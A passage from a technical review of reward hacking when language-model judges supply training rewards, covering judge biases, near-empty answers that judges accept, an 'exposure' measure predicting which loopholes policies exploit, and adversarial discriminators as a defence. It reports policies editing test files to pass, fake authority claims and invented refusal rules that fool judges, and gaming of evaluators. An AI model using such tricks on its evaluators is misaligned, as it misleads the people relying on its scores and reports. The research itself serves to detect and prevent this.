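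Raychev and colleagues' ranking depends on high gold ratings, and there are signs that these were also inflated. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and an answer-only judge of the same size, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. A judge that is given only two responses to one prompt cannot detect this pattern. Each story may seem good by itself, but a user who asked for several would soon notice the repetition.

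The researchers also used a different model, Qwen3-235B, to compare the best policies trained against answer-only and reasoning judges. It preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons (17 of 40 with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges). Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive. However, the Elo leads under the gold judge in those two settings, 135 and 269 points, would imply about 60 wins. Elo predicts individual match-ups only roughly, but the advantage was evidently much smaller under Qwen3-235B than under the gold judge.

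Even if a second judge agrees that a policy's answers have improved, they may not be more correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own judgements of its answers to GSM8K problems, in a format that left little room for reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the correct share stayed near 20%.

Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B. Requiring the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. The policy had found errors that convince language models in general, so adding more judges of the same kind offered limited protection.

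The fix that worked was to make the judge commit to its own answer before it used the policy's, which cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. The judge can work out the answer to a maths problem, but a request for a short story has no single answer. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Raychev and colleagues had people rate the policies' responses. Liu and colleagues discovered the deception in their study by reading the responses themselves.

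## Which flaws of a judge a policy learns to exploit

A judge usually has many flaws before training starts, and a policy learns to exploit only some of them. The best-known flaws are preferences for longer answers, confident wording and text from the judge's own model family. Position bias is also common, but a policy can't exploit it because the software sets the order of the responses.

### Length, confidence and familiar text

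Longer answers are often better, so a judge that prefers them isn't necessarily biased. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated length from quality by having a language model pad an answer without adding substance, then rewrite the padded answer as a plain one, so that both versions carried similar traces of rewriting. The judges, a mix of scalar reward models and general-purpose language models, preferred the padded version about 60% of the time.

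People also compared a sample of the pairs, and their choices showed that a judge's strong preference is not always a flaw. The judges chose answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too. The scalar models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, but on more than half of the pairs that tested for a preference for vague answers or needless jargon.

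Stronger judges seem to be less swayed by length. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless padding to responses, and its measure of verbosity bias fell from 0.547 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to about 0.13 for MiniMax's models. The bias can also reverse. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that several recent scalar models picked the correct solution to a maths problem less often when it was wordy. The models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

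Fein and colleagues measured the preference for confidence by adding an expression of doubt before answers to questions with known solutions. The accuracy of five scalar reward models fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included the doubt. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to a wrong answer stated with doubt. Generative judges have a similar weakness. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two candidates more assertive shifted the verdict probability towards that candidate by 4 to 11 percentage points under the baseline prompt.

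A judge's preference for its own model family is harder to measure because some families write better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) had models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families answer 194 prompts, and other models from the same four families compare the answers in both orders. The Qwen judges looked very biased and the Yi judges not at all when bias was measured as how much more a judge favoured its own family's answers than the rest. But Qwen models had written the strongest answers and Yi models the weakest.

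Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and compared the support they received from different judges. In all four model families, the judge gave its own family's answers more support than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others.

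Much of this may be a preference for familiar text. On average, a judge gave each token of its own family's answers about twice the probability that it gave tokens from other families. Adjusting for this difference cut the family effect by 61%, although this can't prove that familiarity is the cause. The effect also varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found no family bias in Llama and Mistral judges, while *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient towards their own families.

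GRPO should remove most of a fixed bonus that a judge gives to one model family, because all the responses in a group come from the same policy and the algorithm subtracts their mean reward. It doesn't remove a preference for familiar text, because some of the policy's responses will be more predictable to the judge than others. Training can then push the policy towards phrasing that the judge would have used.

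The analogous flaw in a discriminator like POLAR is its preference, described earlier, for outputs written in the reference's style. The policy never sees the references, so it can exploit this flaw only by adopting features that many of them share, such as their usual length, tone and layout.

Fein and colleagues tested whether the score an ordinary scalar reward model gives a response depends on how typical the response is of one language model compared with nine others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Scalar reward models probably pick up this sensitivity as a side effect of their preference data. POLAR's pre-training directly rewards telling models apart, so the effect may well be stronger in POLAR.

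### Answers with almost nothing in them

These biases somewhat raise or lower the judge's rating of a response, but other flaws let a policy get rewarded without doing the task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered one such flaw when a training run collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions with known answers. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, read the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and returned a yes or no.

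During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When Zhao and colleagues then gave the policy 5,000 other questions, it answered 94% of them with only the same short heading, which introduced reasoning that never followed. The judge accepted about 90% of the policy's responses, even though it had the correct answers to compare them with. The run's small KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse.

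To find out how common the flaw was, Zhao and colleagues tested ten existing judges on five sets of questions, using ten near-empty responses. Some were blank or just a punctuation mark, and others were stock phrases for opening a solution, in four languages. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was an error. The table shows most of the existing judges and, in the last row, a repaired one.

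| Judge | Near-empty responses accepted, average | Worst combination of response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

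High accuracy on ordinary responses did not mean that a judge would reject near-empty ones. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge agreed with human graders better than the 7-billion-parameter one did (Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it accepted near-empty responses five times as often.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. Removing the question from the judge's prompt partly supported this. The larger Qwen judge's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. A judge often needs to see questions of the latter kind to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

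Written reasoning did not reliably protect the judges. Adding it, along with a majority vote over five samples, lowered the larger Qwen judge's acceptance rate for near-empty responses from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Zhao and colleagues addressed this flaw by training a judge on similar responses. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these sentences as wrong. They added them to the 160,000 graded responses used to train Multi-sub RM, the judge from *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, and fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined data.

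The fairest comparison is therefore with Multi-sub RM. The extra examples cut the average error from 1.1% to 0.1% and the worst-case error from 11.5% to 2.9%. Most of the improvement over the original Qwen model came with Multi-sub RM's ordinary training, although the two also used different prompts. On the benchmark VerifyBench, accuracy on normal responses fell only slightly, from 95.0% for Multi-sub RM to 94.5% with the extra examples.

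None of the ten test responses appeared in the added training data, so the judge had learned to reject more than the specific strings it was trained on. But the test used fixed responses, and a policy trained against the repaired judge might still learn to exploit a different flaw.

### How a policy finds a flaw

GRPO can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. Length bias is easy for a policy to find because its answers vary in length from the start. A policy that answers questions normally will hardly ever give a single punctuation mark as its whole answer, even if the judge would accept one.

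Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. N is the number of responses in a training step, which is the same for every pattern. Exposure is thus the expected number of undeserved rewards that the judge gives a pattern per step at the start of training.

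The following figures come from one of their runs, with 256 responses per step:

| Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims special authority and declares the answer correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| Declares the answer correct and gestures at a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |

The policy exploited the first pattern, which had clearly increased by step 60 of training, although someone inspecting only the judge would conclude that the second was the bigger problem.

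The main experiment consisted of 36 GRPO runs with seven judges. Each run trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 300 steps on maths problems, and the judge, which had the correct answer, provided the only reward. Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 kinds of worthless response, including bare symbols, random characters, fake system messages and unsupported claims of correctness.

The original policy almost never produced these worthless patterns, with only 19 cases in 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore introduced them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these rates across three versions of the policy, so the same pattern could be rare in one run and common in another while the judge's tendency to accept it stayed the same.

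The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted responses of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. In all 12 runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate was exploited first in only six of these runs, and the policy's most frequent pattern in only two.

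Lyu and colleagues tested exposure more sharply in six further runs, each with only two planted patterns. They chose the patterns so that the policy should exploit one if exposure was the better predictor, and the other if the false-positive rate or the policy's own frequency was, depending on the run. They recorded their predictions before training, and the prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

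Exposure also helped predict when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, a pattern received about 230 to 800 rewards before it took off, and doubling its exposure roughly halved the wait. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in those runs.

One result again shows that a more accurate judge can be less safe as a reward. Other researchers had fine-tuned a small DeepSeek model to check answers, which raised its accuracy as a judge from 93.3% to 97.9%. But the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one.

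Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. Once most responses follow one pattern, the average reward in a group approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and a pattern that the judge accepts more often can overtake it. This happened in three of the six runs with two planted patterns. The false-positive rate probably matters more in long training runs, provided the policy keeps producing the pattern.

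The experiment covers only one small policy and maths problems with integer answers, where the judge had a reference. In the main runs, planted text made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the 12 runs with exploitation started from just three policies. The three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The results are therefore better evidence of which flaw a policy finds first than of how often it finds one unaided. Planting isn't always necessary, since the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw happened without it. Their policy was larger, and their judge accepted stock openings on most questions.

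### Why hard prompts matter

Lyu and colleagues separated hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, from easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. The policy exploited planted patterns in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones, even though some patterns in the easy runs had an exposure as high as 9.4.

The likely explanation is the way GRPO scales rewards within a group. Suppose the judge gives 1 to accepted responses and 0 to the rest. If it accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response has an advantage of

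$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The 7 appears because the training software divides by seven instead of eight when it calculates the standard deviation.

| Responses accepted, out of eight | Advantage of an accepted response | Advantage of a rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

On a hard problem, a worthless response may be the only one that the judge accepts. It then gets an advantage of about 2.5, while a failed attempt at the same trick gets −0.35. On an easy problem where the judge accepts six responses, the trick gets 0.54 if it succeeds and −1.62 if it fails.

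Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of responses to hard problems and 61–67% of responses to easy ones. A trick that succeeds 61% of the time does much better than the average response to a hard problem but no better than the average response to an easy one, so training would reinforce it only on the hard problems. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

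Easy prompts may protect less against exploitation when the judge compares responses. If the reward is a response's win rate against the rest of its group, the average reward is always one half, however good the responses are. Suppose a response that uses a trick beats seven honest ones, and the judge ranks those seven in a consistent order. The response with the trick gets an advantage of about 1.4 whether the prompt is easy or hard. Lyu and colleagues tested only judges that accept or reject single responses, so this prediction rests only on the arithmetic.

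### Auditing a judge before training

Developers can check exposure before training with fairly little compute. They can collect patterns known to fool judges, measure how often their own judge accepts each one, and sample the starting policy to see how often it produces them. Lyu and colleagues used 471 problems to test the judge. For each starting policy and difficulty level, they sampled 4,000 responses, about 5% of what one training run generates. They derived an exposure threshold of 1.92 from runs with four of the judges. In eight of nine runs with the other three, that threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur.

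Such an audit covers only the patterns someone thought to include, so it would probably have missed the invented rules that Liu and colleagues' policies used to mislead their judges.

Blocking a known pattern may not help much either. In each of four extra runs, Lyu and colleagues automatically rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and it switched to another. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

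Something similar can happen with length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a scalar reward model, and subtracted points for every token. With the strongest penalty, 8 points per 100 tokens, responses averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without it. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

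One reason may be that expressing doubt takes extra words. At that setting, a ten-token expression of uncertainty loses 0.8 points, and scalar reward models already tend to score uncertain answers lower.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every response, because the outcome depends on what the policy writes after the correction. They recommend using the corrected judge for a short training run or best-of-N selection, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) together with correctness. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out a shift to another feature.

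## Updating the judge while the policy trains

The judges described so far stay fixed while the policy changes. Late in a long training run, they score responses unlike those in their training data, and the policy has had many chances to find their mistakes. Developers can instead keep training the judge on the policy's current responses.

Updating the judge while the policy trains requires demonstrations, which are responses from people or a stronger model that the policy should learn to match. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and a discriminator learns to tell these answers from the demonstrations. Each answer's reward rises with the discriminator's estimate of the probability that it is a demonstration. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with new answers from the updated policy.

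If long answers score well, the policy learns to produce them. Long answers soon fill the policy's share of the discriminator's training data, so the discriminator stops associating length with demonstrations and long answers lose their scoring advantage.

### Adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced this loop for control problems, in which a policy chooses an action in each situation. They borrowed the idea from generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to produce samples that another can't distinguish from real data. The objective is

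$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\ln D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\ln\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

Here s is the situation and a is the action. For a language model that answers one prompt at a time, s is the prompt and a is the response. The first average covers the actions of the expert who supplied the demonstrations, and the second covers the policy's actions. D is the discriminator's probability that the action came from the expert. Training the discriminator raises the total by making its classifications more accurate, and training the policy lowers it by making its actions look like the expert's. H(π) measures how varied the policy's actions are, and λ sets how much weight that variety gets.

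In an ordinary adversarial network, the generator learns from gradients that pass through the discriminator. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) explains that the policy here is instead trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a reward. This suits language models because gradients can't pass through token sampling.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the result that, with the best possible discriminator, the objective amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's behaviour and the expert's, minus the variety term. That divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the policy should learn the expert's whole range of behaviour, not just its most typical response.

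In a simple example, the demonstrator answers "a" 80% of the time and "b" 20% of the time, while the policy starts by answering "a" 20% of the time and "b" 80% of the time. The table gives the ideal discriminator's probability that each answer is a demonstration.

| Policy answers a | Updated: score for a | Updated: score for b | Frozen: score for a | Frozen: score for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
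| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The frozen discriminator always scores a above b, so without a KL penalty the policy ends up giving only a. The updated one scores them equally once the policy matches the demonstrator, and scores b higher if the policy gives a more often than the demonstrator does. POLAR is a frozen discriminator because its weights don't change while the policy trains.

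### Frozen and updated discriminators

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) compared the two directly. GPT-5.1, rather than humans, wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which in the main test was first fine-tuned on the demonstrations. The discriminators, one per audience, took only eight numbers describing the text as input: its length, another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, and measures of its topic.

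The initial discriminators gave longer responses higher scores. With these discriminators frozen, the policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminators scored a demonstration above a policy response only about 8% of the time. With regular updates, responses stayed near 648 tokens, and the discriminators scored the demonstration higher about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected when the two are indistinguishable.

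Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each policy's responses with those of the original model. These are the shares of comparisons that the trained policy won, leaving out ties:

| Starting policy | Discriminator sees length? | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original model | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
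| Original model | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning alone gave 79.0%, so the frozen discriminator made that policy much worse, while the updated one improved it. But just hiding the length from the discriminator prevented nearly all the damage. For the original model, hiding the length helped far more than updating did. Updating doesn't require anyone to identify the flaw beforehand, but it doesn't always remove the flaw's whole effect.

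Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, observed a different kind of collapse with a frozen judge. They trained a policy to write abstracts of scientific papers. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared a generated abstract with a real one, and the policy earned a reward when Haiku picked the generated abstract as the real one. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters.

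Haiku received only one pair at a time, so it couldn't detect the repetition, just as Raychev and colleagues' judges couldn't detect that most stories began with the same line. A discriminator that trains on many oyster abstracts can learn that an abstract about oysters is probably generated. When Bou and colleagues used an updated 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the abstracts regained roughly their original diversity. They also became almost entirely biomedical, like the real ones, although the policy's prompt never mentioned the field. The comparison with Haiku doesn't isolate the effect of updating the judge, because the Qwen judge trained on real abstracts while Haiku only received instructions.

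### A critic that can declare a tie

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that uses a pairwise generative judge called the critic. The same language model serves as both critic and policy. The critic compares an expert's answer with the policy's, reasons in writing, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. It receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the policy receives 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Both receive a smaller reward for a tie.

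The tie option matters most when the policy gets close to the expert. Without it, the critic can then only guess, so the policy's rewards become random and GRPO trains on noise. Suppose the critic's reward for a tie is 0.55, one of the values the researchers tried. Guessing gives an average reward of 0.5, so the critic does better to declare a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's.

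| Task and policy size | Fine-tuning on expert answers | RARO | Rewards from a program that checks answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems that beat the expert's, 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO came closer to the checking program on Countdown, where the policy combines four numbers to make 24, than on the general maths problems in DeepMath. This is probably because a critic can check a Countdown answer with simple arithmetic, but may have to solve a whole DeepMath problem to see which answer is right. GPT-5 judged the poems, so the last row is subject to the usual doubts about language-model judges.

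Having the critic compare answers seems to have helped. With the smaller DeepMath policy, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the critic judged answers one at a time, and to 38.6% without the tie option. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the effect of the tie option is uncertain.

### Reference answers as the only reward

Bou and colleagues used a simpler judge for their own method, reinforced adversarial learning. The judge takes one answer, writes no reasoning, and returns a single token for "reference" or "generated". The policy's reward is the probability the judge assigns to "reference". The judge is separate from the policy, so it can be much larger.

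They tested the method on tasks with checkable answers but used the checks only for evaluation:

| Task | Fine-tuning on references | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Rewards from a checking program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) | 93.8% |
| Countdown-Code | 44.9% | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) | 85.8% |
| Chemical formulas | 94.5% | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) | 67.9% |

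With the larger judge, the first two results differ from the checking program's by no more than the margin of error. They also required longer training, because the judge has to learn while the policy does. On chemical formulas, the judge did clearly better than the program, perhaps because it could still distinguish between answers in groups where every answer was wrong. But simple fine-tuning beat every form of reinforcement learning on that task.

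These results indicate that an updated judge can work well without comparing responses. They don't show that single-answer judges are better than RARO's critic, since the two studies used different models, tasks and judge sizes.

Bou and colleagues also used a 235-billion-parameter judge to train a 32-billion-parameter policy to write the abstract of a US health research grant from its title alone. Biomedical experts saw each generated abstract beside a real one and mistook the generated one for the real one 55% of the time (±9 points), so they were probably guessing. The rate was 44% for the policy before training and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

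That measures resemblance rather than scientific value. The policy was given only the title, so any preliminary findings in its abstracts were invented, and the reward for this task favours convincing fabrication.

### Forgetting and cycling

A discriminator trained only on the latest responses can forget how to recognise older ones. The policy may then stop using a trick once the discriminator has learned to detect it, and return to it after the discriminator has forgotten. Cai and colleagues saw their policy cycle through a fixed set of such tricks.

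Their remedy was a replay buffer, a store of past responses. Half of the critic's training examples came from the whole history of the run and half from the current batch. Without the buffer, accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest drop from removing any single component.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD), a related method for training a small student model to imitate a stronger teacher that returns only text. A discriminator learns to score the teacher's response above the student's, and its scores serve as the student's rewards. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student performed comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation of chat answers.

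*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) adds a store of past student responses to GAD. The discriminator's ideal score is a log ratio of probabilities, as in POLAR's pre-training. Here the ratio compares how probable a response is among the teacher's responses with how probable it is among the student responses in the discriminator's training data, so changing those student responses changes the reward.

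In one example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. A scores 2.77 above B. If the stored responses contain equal numbers of A and B and make up half of the student examples, the gap shrinks to 2.01. A still ranks higher, but one unusual batch changes the reward less.

Half of each discriminator batch came from the store. These examples replaced fresh ones, so they added no discriminator training. The student still learned only from fresh responses. The researchers trained two kinds of student and had three language models score their answers on four sets of prompts. Using the store raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, on a scale where 50 means parity with the reference answer. Scores were higher than GAD's in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set.

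In the one run analysed in detail, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once in 748 updates, compared with six times without the store. But the store held only about 16 steps' worth of responses, so it can smooth out short swings but, unlike RARO's full history, can't preserve a trick from hundreds of steps earlier.

### Adding a verifier

Many tasks have a partial check. A program can confirm that a bug fix passes its tests, for example, but not that a colleague would want to read it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two signals:

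$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{passes the check}] \times D(\text{response})$$

D is again the probability that the response is a demonstration. A response that fails the check gets no reward, however natural it looks, so the discriminator has to train only on responses that pass.

In bug fixing, training with the discriminator raised the policy's accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training with rewards from the tests alone. The policy trained on the tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs, although it was instructed not to. The policy trained with the discriminator made edits about as small as those of human programmers.

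Story writing has no program to check it, so a language model judged each story by comparing it with a human one. Training on this judge alone made more than half of the stories ominous, compared with 10% of human stories. Adding the discriminator kept the mix of styles closer to the human one and raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, according to GPT-5.5. Training on the judge alone produced a slightly higher win rate.

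The strongest result came from Countdown-Code, which has a deliberate loophole. The policy returns both a solution and the file that tests it, so it can pass by changing the test. When rewards came from the test alone, the policy cheated in more than 96% of its answers, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. With the discriminator, it cheated in 1%, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

The ideal discriminator gives cheating answers a lower score as the policy cheats more often. About 10% of the demonstrations also contained cheating. If half of the policy's passing answers cheat, a rough calculation gives a cheating answer a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest one 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. In the experiment, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell back to almost zero. This protection depends on the demonstrations, because a discriminator can't penalise a trick that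 is as common in them as in the policy's answers.

### Keeping the discriminator and policy in balance

If the discriminator becomes too strong, it gives every policy response a score close to zero. The remaining differences between scores may have little to do with quality, and GRPO can magnify them when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) limited how often the discriminator was updated. Their policy plays chords to a live melody, and rewards for harmony alone had made it repeat a few safe chords. For the first 200 steps, they updated the discriminator once for every five policy updates. After that, they trained it only when the policy's recent average of −log(1 − D) was above 1, where D is the discriminator's score. A single chord sequence reaches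 that level when D is about 0.63, which means the policy was already fooling the discriminator fairly well. The policy's playing became more varied, and the method also did better in a study with 12 expert musicians.

Bou and colleagues used a similar gate that skipped the judge's update when its recent accuracy was too high, but limited the number of skips in a row. For the grant abstracts, they also kept a second copy of the judge that gradually followed the first, and took the rewards from this copy to make them change more smoothly. The clipping in PPO and GRPO restrains how far one update moves the policy.

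A discriminator can also be too weak. Bou and colleagues' policy stopped improving or got worse when they used small judges on Countdown-Code. Developers can update a weak discriminator several times per policy step, but this probably can't make up for a network that is too small to recognise a correct answer. Damani and colleagues' discriminator was no larger than the policy, which may also explain why it achieved little on this task without the verifier.

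Even a capable discriminator may rely on superficial differences. When Damani and colleagues' discriminator read full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down. Giving it short summaries instead made training more stable.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the labels instead. They counted the policy's reasoning as a good example if it reached the same answer as the expert's. They also inserted errors into expert reasoning to make bad examples. Both classes then contained text in the policy's style and in the expert's, so style alone couldn't separate them.

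The best version of the method beat fine-tuning on the demonstrations in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, it scored 85.8%, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning. But matching the expert's final answer is close to having a verifier, so the method is less suited to open-ended writing. Scoring every token was much less stable than giving one score at the end, and it reduced the same model's GSM8K accuracy to 38.4%.

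Fanconi and colleagues found that the learned reward could rise, and the discriminator's accuracy fall towards 50%, without any lasting gain in correct answers. An accuracy near 50% can mean that the policy's outputs match the demonstrations or that the discriminator can no longer detect the differences between them. Developers need a separate measure of quality to tell which has happened.

### Imitation as a ceiling

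A discriminator penalises every difference from the demonstrations, including improvements. Suppose the demonstrators make a slip in 10% of their answers and the policy makes none. An answer with a slip must be a demonstration, so the ideal discriminator scores it 1. A correct answer scores 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or 0.47. If the policy made a slip by chance, training would reinforce it.

RARO's critic has the same problem, because it is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer even when the policy's is better. A reliable verifier avoids this because it gives no reward to an answer with a mistake. The ceiling also matters less when the demonstrations are nearly perfect, as in Bou and colleagues' multiplication task, or much better than the policy's outputs, as in Cai and colleagues' poems.

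### Hardened judges and ensembles

A less compute-intensive option is to train a judge on examples that fool it and then freeze it again. Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge worked well against near-empty responses, but they tested it only on fixed responses. Bukharin and colleagues (2025) built the search for such examples into reward model training, as Wu and colleagues note. This approach adds no computation to each policy update, but the judge needs another round of training when a new trick fools it.

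An ensemble combines several judges in the hope that a response that fools one will not fool the others. Each added judge requires more computation, and the benefit depends on how much the judges' mistakes differ. In Zhou's experiment with maths answers, requiring judges from three model families to agree took about three times as many judge calls as using the Llama judge alone, but still let through 55% of the wrong answers, hardly fewer than the Llama judge did.

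Ensembles can be better than human experts at recognising generated text. Five leading language models mistook Bou and colleagues' generated grant abstracts for real ones 35% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the experts. In both experiments, though, the ensemble evaluated only a finished policy. A policy trained against an ensemble could learn to exploit the mistakes the judges share.

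### Results over longer runs

Bou and colleagues ran the longest of these tests, with about 3,000 steps on multiplication and 4,000 on Countdown-Code. Policies with large judges were still improving late in those runs. The grant experiment lasted at least 2,000 steps, and the rate at which abstracts fooled the language models repeatedly dropped and recovered, even with a replay buffer and the slower copy of the judge. RARO was stable on maths, but on poetry its rewards and validation score oscillated as they trended upward.

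Ma and colleagues' run of 748 updates is harder to interpret because it may have ended before a deceptive strategy could appear. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with fixed judges, the gold ratings of deceptive policies began to climb quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps. The batch sizes differ, so the step counts aren't strictly comparable.

An updated discriminator should have a good chance of catching the trick that Liu and colleagues found, because normal demonstrations contain no refusals of harmless requests that cite an invented rule, but none of these studies tested this. The evidence that updating works over thousands of steps comes mainly from tasks with short, exact answers, where a policy has few ways to deceive the judge.
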